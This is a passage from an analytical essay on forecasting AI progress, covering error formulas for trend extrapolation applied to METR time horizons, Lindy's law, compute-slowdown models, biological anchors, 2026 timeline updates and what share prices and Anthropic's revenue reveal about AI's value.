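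A more flexible rule, which combined calendar time with cumulative production, fitted past costs well but made such large errors on later data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The choice among the remaining rules mattered little, since predictability varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

### A formula for the error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of such a forecast should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

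y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock permanently shifts later costs, so a forecast should start from the latest data point rather than the fitted line.

Suppose the record contains m yearly changes and the forecast looks τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of K², is

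(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The term τ comes from future shocks, which add up year after year even if the forecaster knows the slope exactly. The term τ²/m comes from error in estimating the slope. The estimated slope is the total change over the record divided by m. Past shocks leave an error of about K/√m in this estimate, which shrinks as the record gets longer, and projecting τ years ahead multiplies that error by τ. The factor in front is needed because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few years.

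The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the record, m. At longer horizons, uncertainty in the slope contributes more error than the other term.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on six years of data and extending up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies because good and bad years tended to come in runs. A version that allows for these runs matched the data well.

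The test makes extrapolation look more accurate than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose full records showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which to leave out. Even among the remaining technologies, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted when forecasts looked more than about 11 years ahead.

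The solar panel forecast in "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" shows how wide an honest error range can be. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. The paper gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. For 2024, its formula gives a central estimate of 27 cents in 2013 dollars and a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.28. By then, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for about 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars. The price had fallen much faster than the trend but was still just inside the range.

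### Applying the formula to AI

METR's series covers about seven years, so m is 7. K is harder to choose. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier. Their two fitted relations give a K of about 0.6 or 0.9 for a doubling time of seven months, which is shorter than any in their sample. The table uses the lower value and shows the factor by which a typical forecast would be too high or too low.

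| Years ahead | 5-year record | 7-year record | 30-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 22 | 12 | 5.3 |

A three-year forecast from seven years of data has a typical error of a factor of 4.6, or about 15 months of progress at a seven-month doubling time. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises the factor to nearly 7. Someone who predicted 35-fold growth and saw 512-fold growth would have missed by a factor of 15, which is a large error but not an extraordinary one.

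METR's original trend has already been tested in this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and a seven-month doubling time implied a horizon of six to seven hours by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, available by then, reached about 40 hours. The trend was therefore too low by a factor of six, while the formula gives a typical error of about a factor of three for a projection that far ahead. METR changed its tasks in between, so the exact ratio means little.

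Testing more models would not improve the slope estimate much. In a random walk, the estimated slope depends only on the first and last points of the record, so models in between mostly improve the estimate of the noise. This is a problem for extrapolations based on data from 2024 onward. Those years are probably the most relevant, but they contain only two full yearly changes, and the formula gives no finite error for fewer than four. Splitting the years into quarters would produce a finite error but would not make the slope any more certain.

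All of this is based on the history of unit costs, and nobody knows whether test performance behaves the same way. I would treat the errors in the table as minimums, because the formula assumes that the underlying slope never changes.

### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Scott Alexander asks the cruder question of how long people should expect a trend to last if they don't know what drives it ("The Sigmoids Won't Save You," Astral Codex Ten). He starts with forecasters who predicted an end to falling birth rates, solar growth and AI progress too early, though he allows that South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in 2025.

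The 53 technologies are better evidence than this one-sided list, since nobody selected them for how their forecasts failed. Simple extrapolation about a decade ahead showed no clear bias toward overestimating or underestimating their progress. This supports Alexander's advice to take the existing trend as the default, at least for technologies that have been improving steadily.

To say how long the default should last, he uses Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott devised a version of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. Gott reasoned that he had a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of the wall's life. If so, it would last for another third to three times its present age, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Gott published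 the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and also applied it there to the survival of the human species.

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old in 2026. If f is the fraction of the trend's life that has already passed, its total life is 7/f years. The trend ends within two years if 7/f is less than 9, that is, if f is greater than 7/9. If f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

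More generally, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *s*) of lasting at least another *s* years. When *s* equals *a*, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. The mean is infinite because very long lives are likely enough to raise the average without limit. For example, a seven-year trend has a 10% chance of lasting at least another 63 years and a 1% chance of lasting at least another 693.

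Alexander first states the rule in terms of the average and then uses the median. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that these two versions are incompatible. Both assume a Pareto distribution, in which something that has lasted a years has a (a/(a + s))^α chance of surviving another s years, but they need different values of α. The writer Nassim Taleb's model gives a third value. In it, a thing's health follows a random walk, and the thing ends when its health hits a lower limit.

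| Version | α | Chance a seven-year trend ends within two years | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taleb's random wandering | 0.5 | 12% | 21 years | infinite |
| Median equals present age | 1 | 22% | 7 years | infinite |
| Mean equals present age | 2 | 40% | 2.9 years | 7 years |

### The assumption behind the 22%

The calculation assumes that f is still equally likely to take any value once we know that the trend is seven years old. The physicist Carlton Caves thinks this assumption is Gott's mistake. Someone who comes across a thing without knowing its age is, almost trivially, as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second. But *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that once they learn the age, the prediction depends on what they already believed about how long such things last. Gott's rule follows only if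 the prior probability of a total lifespan T is proportional to 1/T², which is the assumption of someone who can identify no typical timescale.

Caves illustrated the point in 1999 with six dogs, each more than ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered two-to-one odds. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. All six dogs had died by 2008.

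Ord explains how the rule can do well in tests and still give absurd answers like these. Suppose we guess, in each year of every person's life, that they will live as many more years as they have already lived. Exactly half the guesses will be too low and half too high. The guesses are well calibrated as a group, but those for babies and the old are wildly wrong. Gott's successes were of this kind. He predicted 95% ranges for how much longer 44 New York plays would run, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell within them, but the ranges were very wide, from 1/39 of a play's age at the time to 39 times that age.

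Ord also offers a better justification for using the rule on AI. Suppose a trend has the same chance of breaking every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year the trend survives is evidence that the chance is low, though the chance itself doesn't change. If every value was equally likely at the start, a trend that has survived seven years has a one-in-nine chance of breaking in the next year and a 20% chance of breaking within two, close to Alexander's figure.

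This argument fails if the yearly risk cannot be close to zero, or if it rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age. An AI trend that requires spending to triple every year looks more like the second case, since each year brings spending much closer to the limit of what anyone can pay.

### Start dates, limits and airspeed records

Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary starting point. If we count from 2012, when AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning, the chance that the trend ends within two years falls to 13%. If we count from early 2024, when Epoch AI finds that progress sped up, it rises to almost 50%. Alexander says the clock should start when the trend last changed shape, which favors the 2024 date. By that rule a speedup also ends a trend, so the 22% calculated from 2019 is the chance of a change in either direction, not just of a plateau.

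One reader of the Astral Codex Ten essay objected on the forum Hacker News that people don't discover trends at random moments. More people hear about a trend as it grows, so someone who has just heard of one is probably closer to its end. If the chance of noticing a trend rises in proportion to the share of its life that has passed, the chance that a trend that has lasted seven years will end within the next two becomes 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. This is a fair objection to using the rule for fads, but researchers who have followed AI since 2019 didn't discover the trend late.

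Another reader pointed to the supply of chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centers had grown 15-fold in three years, partly because it could outbid other customers for existing factory capacity. Little of that capacity was left, and new factories take years to build. Caves's criticism applies fully here, because these timescales are known. At the recent pace, a single training run in 2030 would need an investment of about $7 trillion. Anyone who knows this should give the compute trend a much lower chance of lasting another four years than the 64% that Alexander's rule gives a seven-year trend.

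Airspeed records show that a trend can end with little warning, even after it has accelerated. The records rose by about 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. That year a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat the old record by the equivalent of 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the average pace jumped to 129 miles per hour a year. The last record was set in 1976. An observer that year who judged by the trend's age would have given it less than a 3% chance of ending within two years if they counted from the first record in 1903, or 9% if they counted from 1956.

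A single miss doesn't refute a rule that gives such misses a 3% chance. Alexander replies, more convincingly, that he recommends the rule only to people who treat a trend as a black box. An engineer could have calculated the top speed of those engines, and an economist could have noticed that no government wanted to pay for the next kind. He applies the same standard to AI, arguing that those who predict an early plateau should either model data centers and algorithms explicitly or accept the default.

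That is reasonable, but it limits the default's usefulness. Anyone who has looked at AI budgets knows something about what drives the trend. We have also learned little from the trend's survival since May 2026, because the rule gave it a 92% chance of lasting another seven months.

### Projecting compute instead of the calendar

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model one of the causes directly. They ask what happens to METR's time horizons if computing power grows more slowly. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, so more training compute and better algorithms both lengthen it. Algorithms improve through experiments, and experiments need compute too. Compute therefore matters twice, and in the long run

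growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and λ/β is the long-run growth in algorithmic efficiency per unit of growth in experimental compute. If both stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To check that ε is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic axes, horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line that flattened a little at the top. ε was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a horizon nearly three times as long. Two families are not much evidence, and most of these horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

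In OpenAI's own spending forecast, as reported in September 2025, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly after that. In a projection based on that forecast, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period. If the growth rate halves two years from now, a milestone two years away on the old trend arrives on time, one four years away takes six years, and one six years away takes ten. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays are longer still, and even one-week tasks arrive seven years late, compared with two in the main forecast.

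The 2026 data fit this model badly. On the seven-month trend, starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, a 40-hour horizon was due around the beginning of 2028, but it arrived in 2026. This was before the planned slowdown in spending, so it tests the claim that horizons grow in proportion to compute, but not the predicted delay. Under that claim, for the doubling time to fall from 7 months to 3.6, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to about 15-fold a year. No developer is known to have expanded its compute that fast.

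The most likely reason for the mismatch is that Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume, in their main model, that only experimental compute improves algorithms, not research labor. This rules out a feedback loop between AI and AI research, and they say their forecast holds only until such a loop begins. If METR is right that AI causes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, research labor already matters more than the model assumes. The growth in algorithmic efficiency during 2026 also suggests this, though some of that growth surely came from the larger number of experiments that companies could run.

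The paper also sketches a version of its model that includes labor, using an estimate that labor contributes about two-thirds of the input to algorithmic research. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of horizons by about 45%. Using the same version, we calculate that if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, effective research labor, including help from AI, would have to grow almost sevenfold *every year* to keep horizons on their old trend. A single large jump in AI's usefulness would speed up research for a while, but in this model the benefit fades as new ideas become harder to find.

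## Setting the level that would count as transformative

A projection gives a number, such as 10²⁷ operations or a 2,000-hour task, but forecasters still have to decide what an AI system at that level could do. They first based the threshold for transformative AI on the human brain. Many now base it on the length of human projects or on how much AI speeds up research. The choice of threshold can move a forecast by years even if the trend line stays the same.

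### The brain as a yardstick

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked up from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose output engineers could already imitate. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he counts about a million patches of the image in which the retina detects edges and motion, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes

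10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴. Moravec called this step risky, since it assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as much per cubic centimeter as the retina does. He found some support in chess. IBM's Deep Blue had roughly matched Garry Kasparov with a thirtieth of that power. Moravec thought Kasparov might plausibly apply the same fraction of his brain's capacity to chess, but he chose that fraction after he knew Deep Blue's.

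In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, Ray Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023 and one cent to buy it around 2037. By 2049, he expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as all human brains combined.

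In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec correctly predicted that cheap machines would reach his estimate of the brain's computing power in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in 2025 for $2,000, performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second on 32-bit numbers. These operations are not quite the general-purpose instructions that Moravec counted, but the match is close enough. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was more than 100 times too high. If price-performance keeps improving by 30% a year, then in the late 2040s $1,000 will buy the computing power he attributed to a brain.

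Kurzweil overestimated how fast computing per dollar would grow, and he also set a higher threshold. A threshold 200 times higher takes less than eight more years to reach if computing per dollar doubles every year, as he assumed, but 20 more years if it grows 30% a year.

We can't tell from either hardware date when machines will think like people. An essay from the Foresight Institute, written before IBM finished its Roadrunner supercomputer in 2008, already rated the company's $30 million Blue Gene machines above 10¹⁴ operations a second, but nobody had a human-level program to run on them. Moravec had expected something like this, because he thought no one would use a $20 million machine just to imitate one person. In his view, AI improved as fast as researchers got better computers.

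The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec which researchers he meant. If the typical researcher's computer determined the pace of progress, Hanson argued, one could speed up AI enormously by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). The question was a good one, since a handful of companies with huge clusters later made much of the progress.

Moravec's comparison also leaves out training. A $2,000 card that runs at 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 30,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, roughly what a large training run uses. AI did become far more capable in the decade Moravec named, but this required training runs too large for any cheap machine.

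### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore estimated how many operations it would take to *train* a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford them. Her main formula is

training compute = F × H × KP^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of data points needed to train them, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience the model needs before the training process can tell whether a change made it better or worse. (This is a different quantity from METR's time horizon, despite the name.)

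Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴. With a horizon of 30 seconds and roughly one data point per parameter, the formula gives about 10³² operations. She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and a horizon of years gives a far higher total.

Cotra combined three versions of this calculation with three other comparisons. The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary of her report, and the weights are hers.

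| Anchor | Assumption | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a brain's first 32 years | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
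| Neural network, long horizon | Horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low. Cotra reached that figure by assuming the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm and performed 10⁴ operations a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, a population of about 10²¹ such animals would perform 10⁴¹ operations.

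The lifetime anchor starts from a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, which comes to 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI models need much more data than children do. She also ruled out anything below 10²³ operations and discounted values up to 10²⁷, since some company would probably have built such a profitable model already if so little computation were enough. These two adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

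Each anchor is a probability distribution spanning several orders of magnitude, and Cotra combined them in a weighted average. She then assumed that computing prices would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending on one training run would top out at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

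Cotra shortened her median from about 2050 to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson added feedback from AI to AI research in 2023 and got 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox then put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Davidson's model in 2025 and got 2030.

Most of that change came from the curve. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, and said she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of her model. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this underestimate led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

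Growth that fast brings the anchors' dates closer together. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020, it passes the lifetime anchor in late 2024, the medium-horizon anchor in 2031 and the evolution anchor in 2037. The lifetime and evolution anchors are thus 13 years apart, although they differ by 13 orders of magnitude in compute. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the choice of anchor hardly mattered and that one bad parameter spoiled an otherwise excellent forecast.

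This probably overstates how accurate the anchors were. At the same pace, effective compute will reach about 10³¹ at the end of 2027. If AI can replace human AI researchers by then, as some forecasters now expect, the medium-horizon anchor would have been about 3,000 times too high. Only the lifetime anchor, which Cotra thought unlikely, would have had a median below the true requirement.

Critics attacked the anchors from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the elaborate model depended on one or two growth rates. This turned out to be the most useful criticism, although he had mainly worried about Moore's Law.

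Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays a further problem raised by David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra judged how much less efficient a model would be than a brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have come out much the same in 2000 or 2040, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020 in particular. This weakens the link between the anchors and the date from which algorithmic progress is supposed to count.

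In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the report as a way to set limits on the date of transformative AI, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. The report has held up well so far as an upper bound, but people quoted its median far more often than its bounds.

Cotra also defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. Some people who still use that demanding definition expect transformative AI in the mid-2040s, so part of the apparent twenty-year error comes from comparing her date with forecasts of milestones that are easier to reach.

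### Why a month or a year of work

Forecasters who use METR's data need to set the threshold as a task length instead of a number of operations. They usually base it on how people divide up work. Most research projects take weeks or months, so a model that could complete them from a written brief could replace the people who do them now. Longer programs can be handed from one worker to the next. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if the average employee stays at an AI company for less than a year, a succession of such employees must already be doing useful long-term work.

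That argument overlooks the need to coordinate the work. Someone has to choose the projects, divide a year-long project into month-long tasks and notice when a result from months earlier was wrong. Doing this well may itself require a long time horizon.

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, tried to define the threshold precisely. Its Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the same update.

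Holding the curve fixed shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose the 50% time horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, as reported for GPT-6 Astra, and doubles every 3.6 months. A work month is about 167 hours and a work year about 2,000. Suppose also that β is 1 in METR's success formula. A model then has an 80% chance of completing a task a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, and a 99% chance of completing one a ninety-ninth as long.

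| Required task length | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | April 2027 | December 2027 | April 2029 |
| One year | May 2028 | December 2028 | May 2030 |
| Three years | November 2028 | June 2029 | November 2030 |

The earliest and latest dates are three and a half years apart, even though every entry uses the same starting point and doubling time. If horizons doubled every seven months, the gap would be almost seven years. A vague threshold therefore matters little while growth is very fast, but it would matter more if growth slowed. The last column is the least trustworthy because it extends the success formula to a level of reliability that METR's tasks can barely test.

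Whether a 50% success rate is enough depends on how easily someone can recognize a success. A developer who can test a program automatically can run five attempts and keep one that works. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one of the five will succeed 97% of the time. Repeated attempts help less when a model fails the same tasks every time, as GPT-5 did with about a third of the tasks near its horizon. They don't help at all when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, as with many choices of research direction.

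Ordinary jobs are harder to capture. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* recalls that the early reasoning models improved greatly at mathematics and code without learning to book a flight or organize an event. One senior employee at an AI company had hoped that training on checkable tasks would carry over to everything else, and lengthened their forecast when it didn't. By January 2026, many people thought newer agents were beginning to close this gap. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still thinks it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate white-collar work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he blames the models' limited ability to learn on the job, which METR's tasks barely measure.

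The AI Futures Project has lost some confidence in task length as a measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, until it reaches about 20. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, with the uplift minus one doubling every five months. That quantity would take 4.2 doublings to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of May 2028.

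The forecast is less sensitive to this threshold. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The main uncertainty is now the starting uplift. METR's trial had found an uplift of at most 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported about 4. With everything else unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 in August 2026 puts the Automated Coder in May 2029, while an uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027.

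### The forecasts of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier. They focus on the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

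The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, together with its guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Eighty percent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made the pace about 1.7 times as fast. In Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then compared several ways of getting to a date.

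| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speedup gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
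| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The five methods are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of them depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its employees report about themselves. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers, the same calculation would give only a 1.3-fold increase attributable to AI.

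The earliest date deserves the least weight. To produce it, the group discarded every simulated future that didn't match the speedup, which was more than 96% of them in Kokotajlo's version. The remaining futures are the extreme tail of a model that had just failed, and the group could not settle on why. When they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

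Still, some of the simpler methods don't require the acceleration to continue. The straight-line extension of research taste assumes only that the recent pace holds, and it reaches the threshold in 2027. Someone who rejects that result has to argue that the recent pace is a temporary jump or that the threshold for replacing researchers is higher than the group thinks.

### Erdil's date for full automation

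Ege Erdil gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. A forecast of 2027 for automating AI research is for a different milestone, so the 13-year gap does not necessarily mean the forecasters disagree. A company could automate all of its AI research while people still did most of the world's other work, particularly if robots lagged behind.

A debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo provides a fairer comparison because both answered the same question. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that even Erdil's figure would justify serious preparation.

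The remaining disagreement is mostly about the curve. Kokotajlo and Erdil could agree on the month in which AI first replaces human researchers and still expect very different curves after it. Kokotajlo expects automated research to accelerate progress a great deal, after which weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data would "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil doubts that better AI systems could keep making so much progress with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. He gives that kind of runaway improvement a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

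Other people accept that AI may automate research but disagree about what would follow. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects automated research to produce AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. In his view, a Superhuman AI Researcher would be the wrong threshold for a forecast about jobs, even if someone predicted its arrival accurately.

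Erdil has made some predictions that people can check sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

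## Reading share prices, investment and revenue as evidence

People use financial data about AI in two arguments. Some extend a curve of share prices or company revenue into the future, as others do with training compute. Others treat today's prices and spending as a forecast, because investors and managers are risking a lot of money on AI and their choices should reflect what they expect it to be worth. The same chart can appear in both arguments, but an extrapolation fails when growth changes pace, while a market forecast fails when investors are mistaken. Prices also provide no evidence of what investors expect if they would have been the same whatever investors believed.

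### Why share indexes rise without AI

A broad share index rises roughly exponentially over decades, partly because companies reinvest their profits. If they keep half their profits and earn 12% a year on the money, profits grow by 6% a year and double every 12 years. Companies as a group can only do this if the economy they sell to is also growing. Income per head in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years, according to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Population growth and inflation add to sales measured in dollars.

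The committee that runs the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, also replaces firms that shrink or fail with ones that have grown. The index still includes a failing firm's losses until the committee removes it, but it doesn't stay tied to a dying industry. All of this lifted American shares for most of the twentieth century, so a rising index is not by itself evidence about AI.

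Share prices can rise faster than profits for a while if investors pay more for each dollar of profit. Suppose profits grow by 6% a year and the price per dollar of yearly profit doubles from $20 to $40 in five years. The share index then rises by 22% a year, mostly because investors are paying more per dollar of profit, which can't continue. After another 15 years at that pace, they would be paying $320.

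Past price rises are also weak evidence of future ones, because other investors have seen them too. If everyone knew that an index would rise by 30% next year, they would buy now, and most of the rise would happen today. Most of the remaining price movement is a reaction to news. Yearly returns on American shares typically vary by 15 to 20 percentage points around their average, so a five-year average has an error of about 8 points, which is as large as the long-run return. Economists have found that shares that beat the market over the past year tend to keep beating it for some months, but this momentum fades or reverses over several years.

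The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, rose from 752 at the end of 1994 to 5,049 in March 2000, or about 44% a year. Extending that line to October 2002 gives roughly 13,000, but the index had fallen to 1,114 by then. People who expected the internet to change the economy were right, but those who bought the index at its peak didn't get their money back until 2015, not counting dividends.

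Japan's Nikkei 225 more than tripled in the five years to December 1989. By March 2009 it had fallen 82%, and it didn't pass its 1989 peak until February 2024. Japan remained a rich country with successful companies throughout, so even the slow, ordinary rise of a share index isn't guaranteed over a working lifetime.

Vanguard's *Cumulative returns of the broad U.S. stock market* compares the AI boom with four earlier investment cycles, in railroads, cars, oil and gas, and telecommunications. In some of them, American shares gained around 100% or more before declining, and some ended below their long-term trend. About three years in, the AI cycle is above the trend, but that doesn't distinguish it from the cycles that ended below it.

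### Yardeni's profit forecast

In May 2026 the market strategist Ed Yardeni named the current rally after Buzz Lightyear, the *Toy Story* astronaut, because he expects demand for AI computing to grow "to infinity and beyond". Benzinga's *The ‘Buzz Lightyear’ Market* reports that, by his count, analysts' long-term forecasts for growth in S&P 500 profits had risen above 20% a year, and adds that this may exceed the level at the peak in 2000.

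Corporate profits can grow 20% a year for a few years. Over five years, they would grow to 2.5 times their original size, while an economy growing 5% a year before adjusting for inflation would grow to 1.3 times its size. Over 20 years, profits would grow 38-fold and the economy less than threefold. American corporate profits are now roughly a tenth of GDP, so they would by then exceed GDP.

Besides extending a price chart, Yardeni argues that capital expenditure on AI, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, will raise profits. In the short run, the way companies account for this spending makes that happen almost automatically. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of chips from Nvidia, which makes $60 of profit on the sale. Nvidia counts the $60 at once, but the buyer spreads its $100 cost over four years. If the buyer earns nothing from the chips, the two companies'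 combined profit is $35 higher in the first year, and $25 lower in each of the next three, than it would have been without the sale. Rapid growth in spending can therefore raise the profits of an index that contains both companies before anyone knows whether the chips will pay for themselves.

### Anthropic's revenue against its own trend

Revenue is a better measure of usefulness than share prices are, since customers have to keep paying. The forum debate of May 2026 centered on Anthropic's revenue, which had grown 300-fold in three years. That is an average of 6.7-fold a year, or a doubling every 4.4 months. At that pace, revenue would reach $9 trillion a year in 2029 and $2.7 quadrillion a year in 2032.

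The critic who did this calculation to show that it was absurd also offered bets on nearer dates. One was that Anthropic would not reach the $125 billion that the trend projects for the end of 2026. Anthropic has since gone public and had to publish accounts, so we can compare the trend with newer figures.

| End of month, 2026 | Trend, starting from $30 billion in March | Reported annual run rate |
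|---|---|---|
| July | $57 billion | over $65 billion |
| September | $78 billion | about $71 billion |
| October | $91 billion | about $81 billion |
| December | $125 billion | not yet known |

The July figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The later figures come from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026), which draws on the company's filing with regulators. Revenue was above the trend until summer and then fell below it. To reach $125 billion by the end of December, it would have to grow by 54% in two months. At October's pace of 14% a month, it would reach about $105 billion, so the critic will probably be right.

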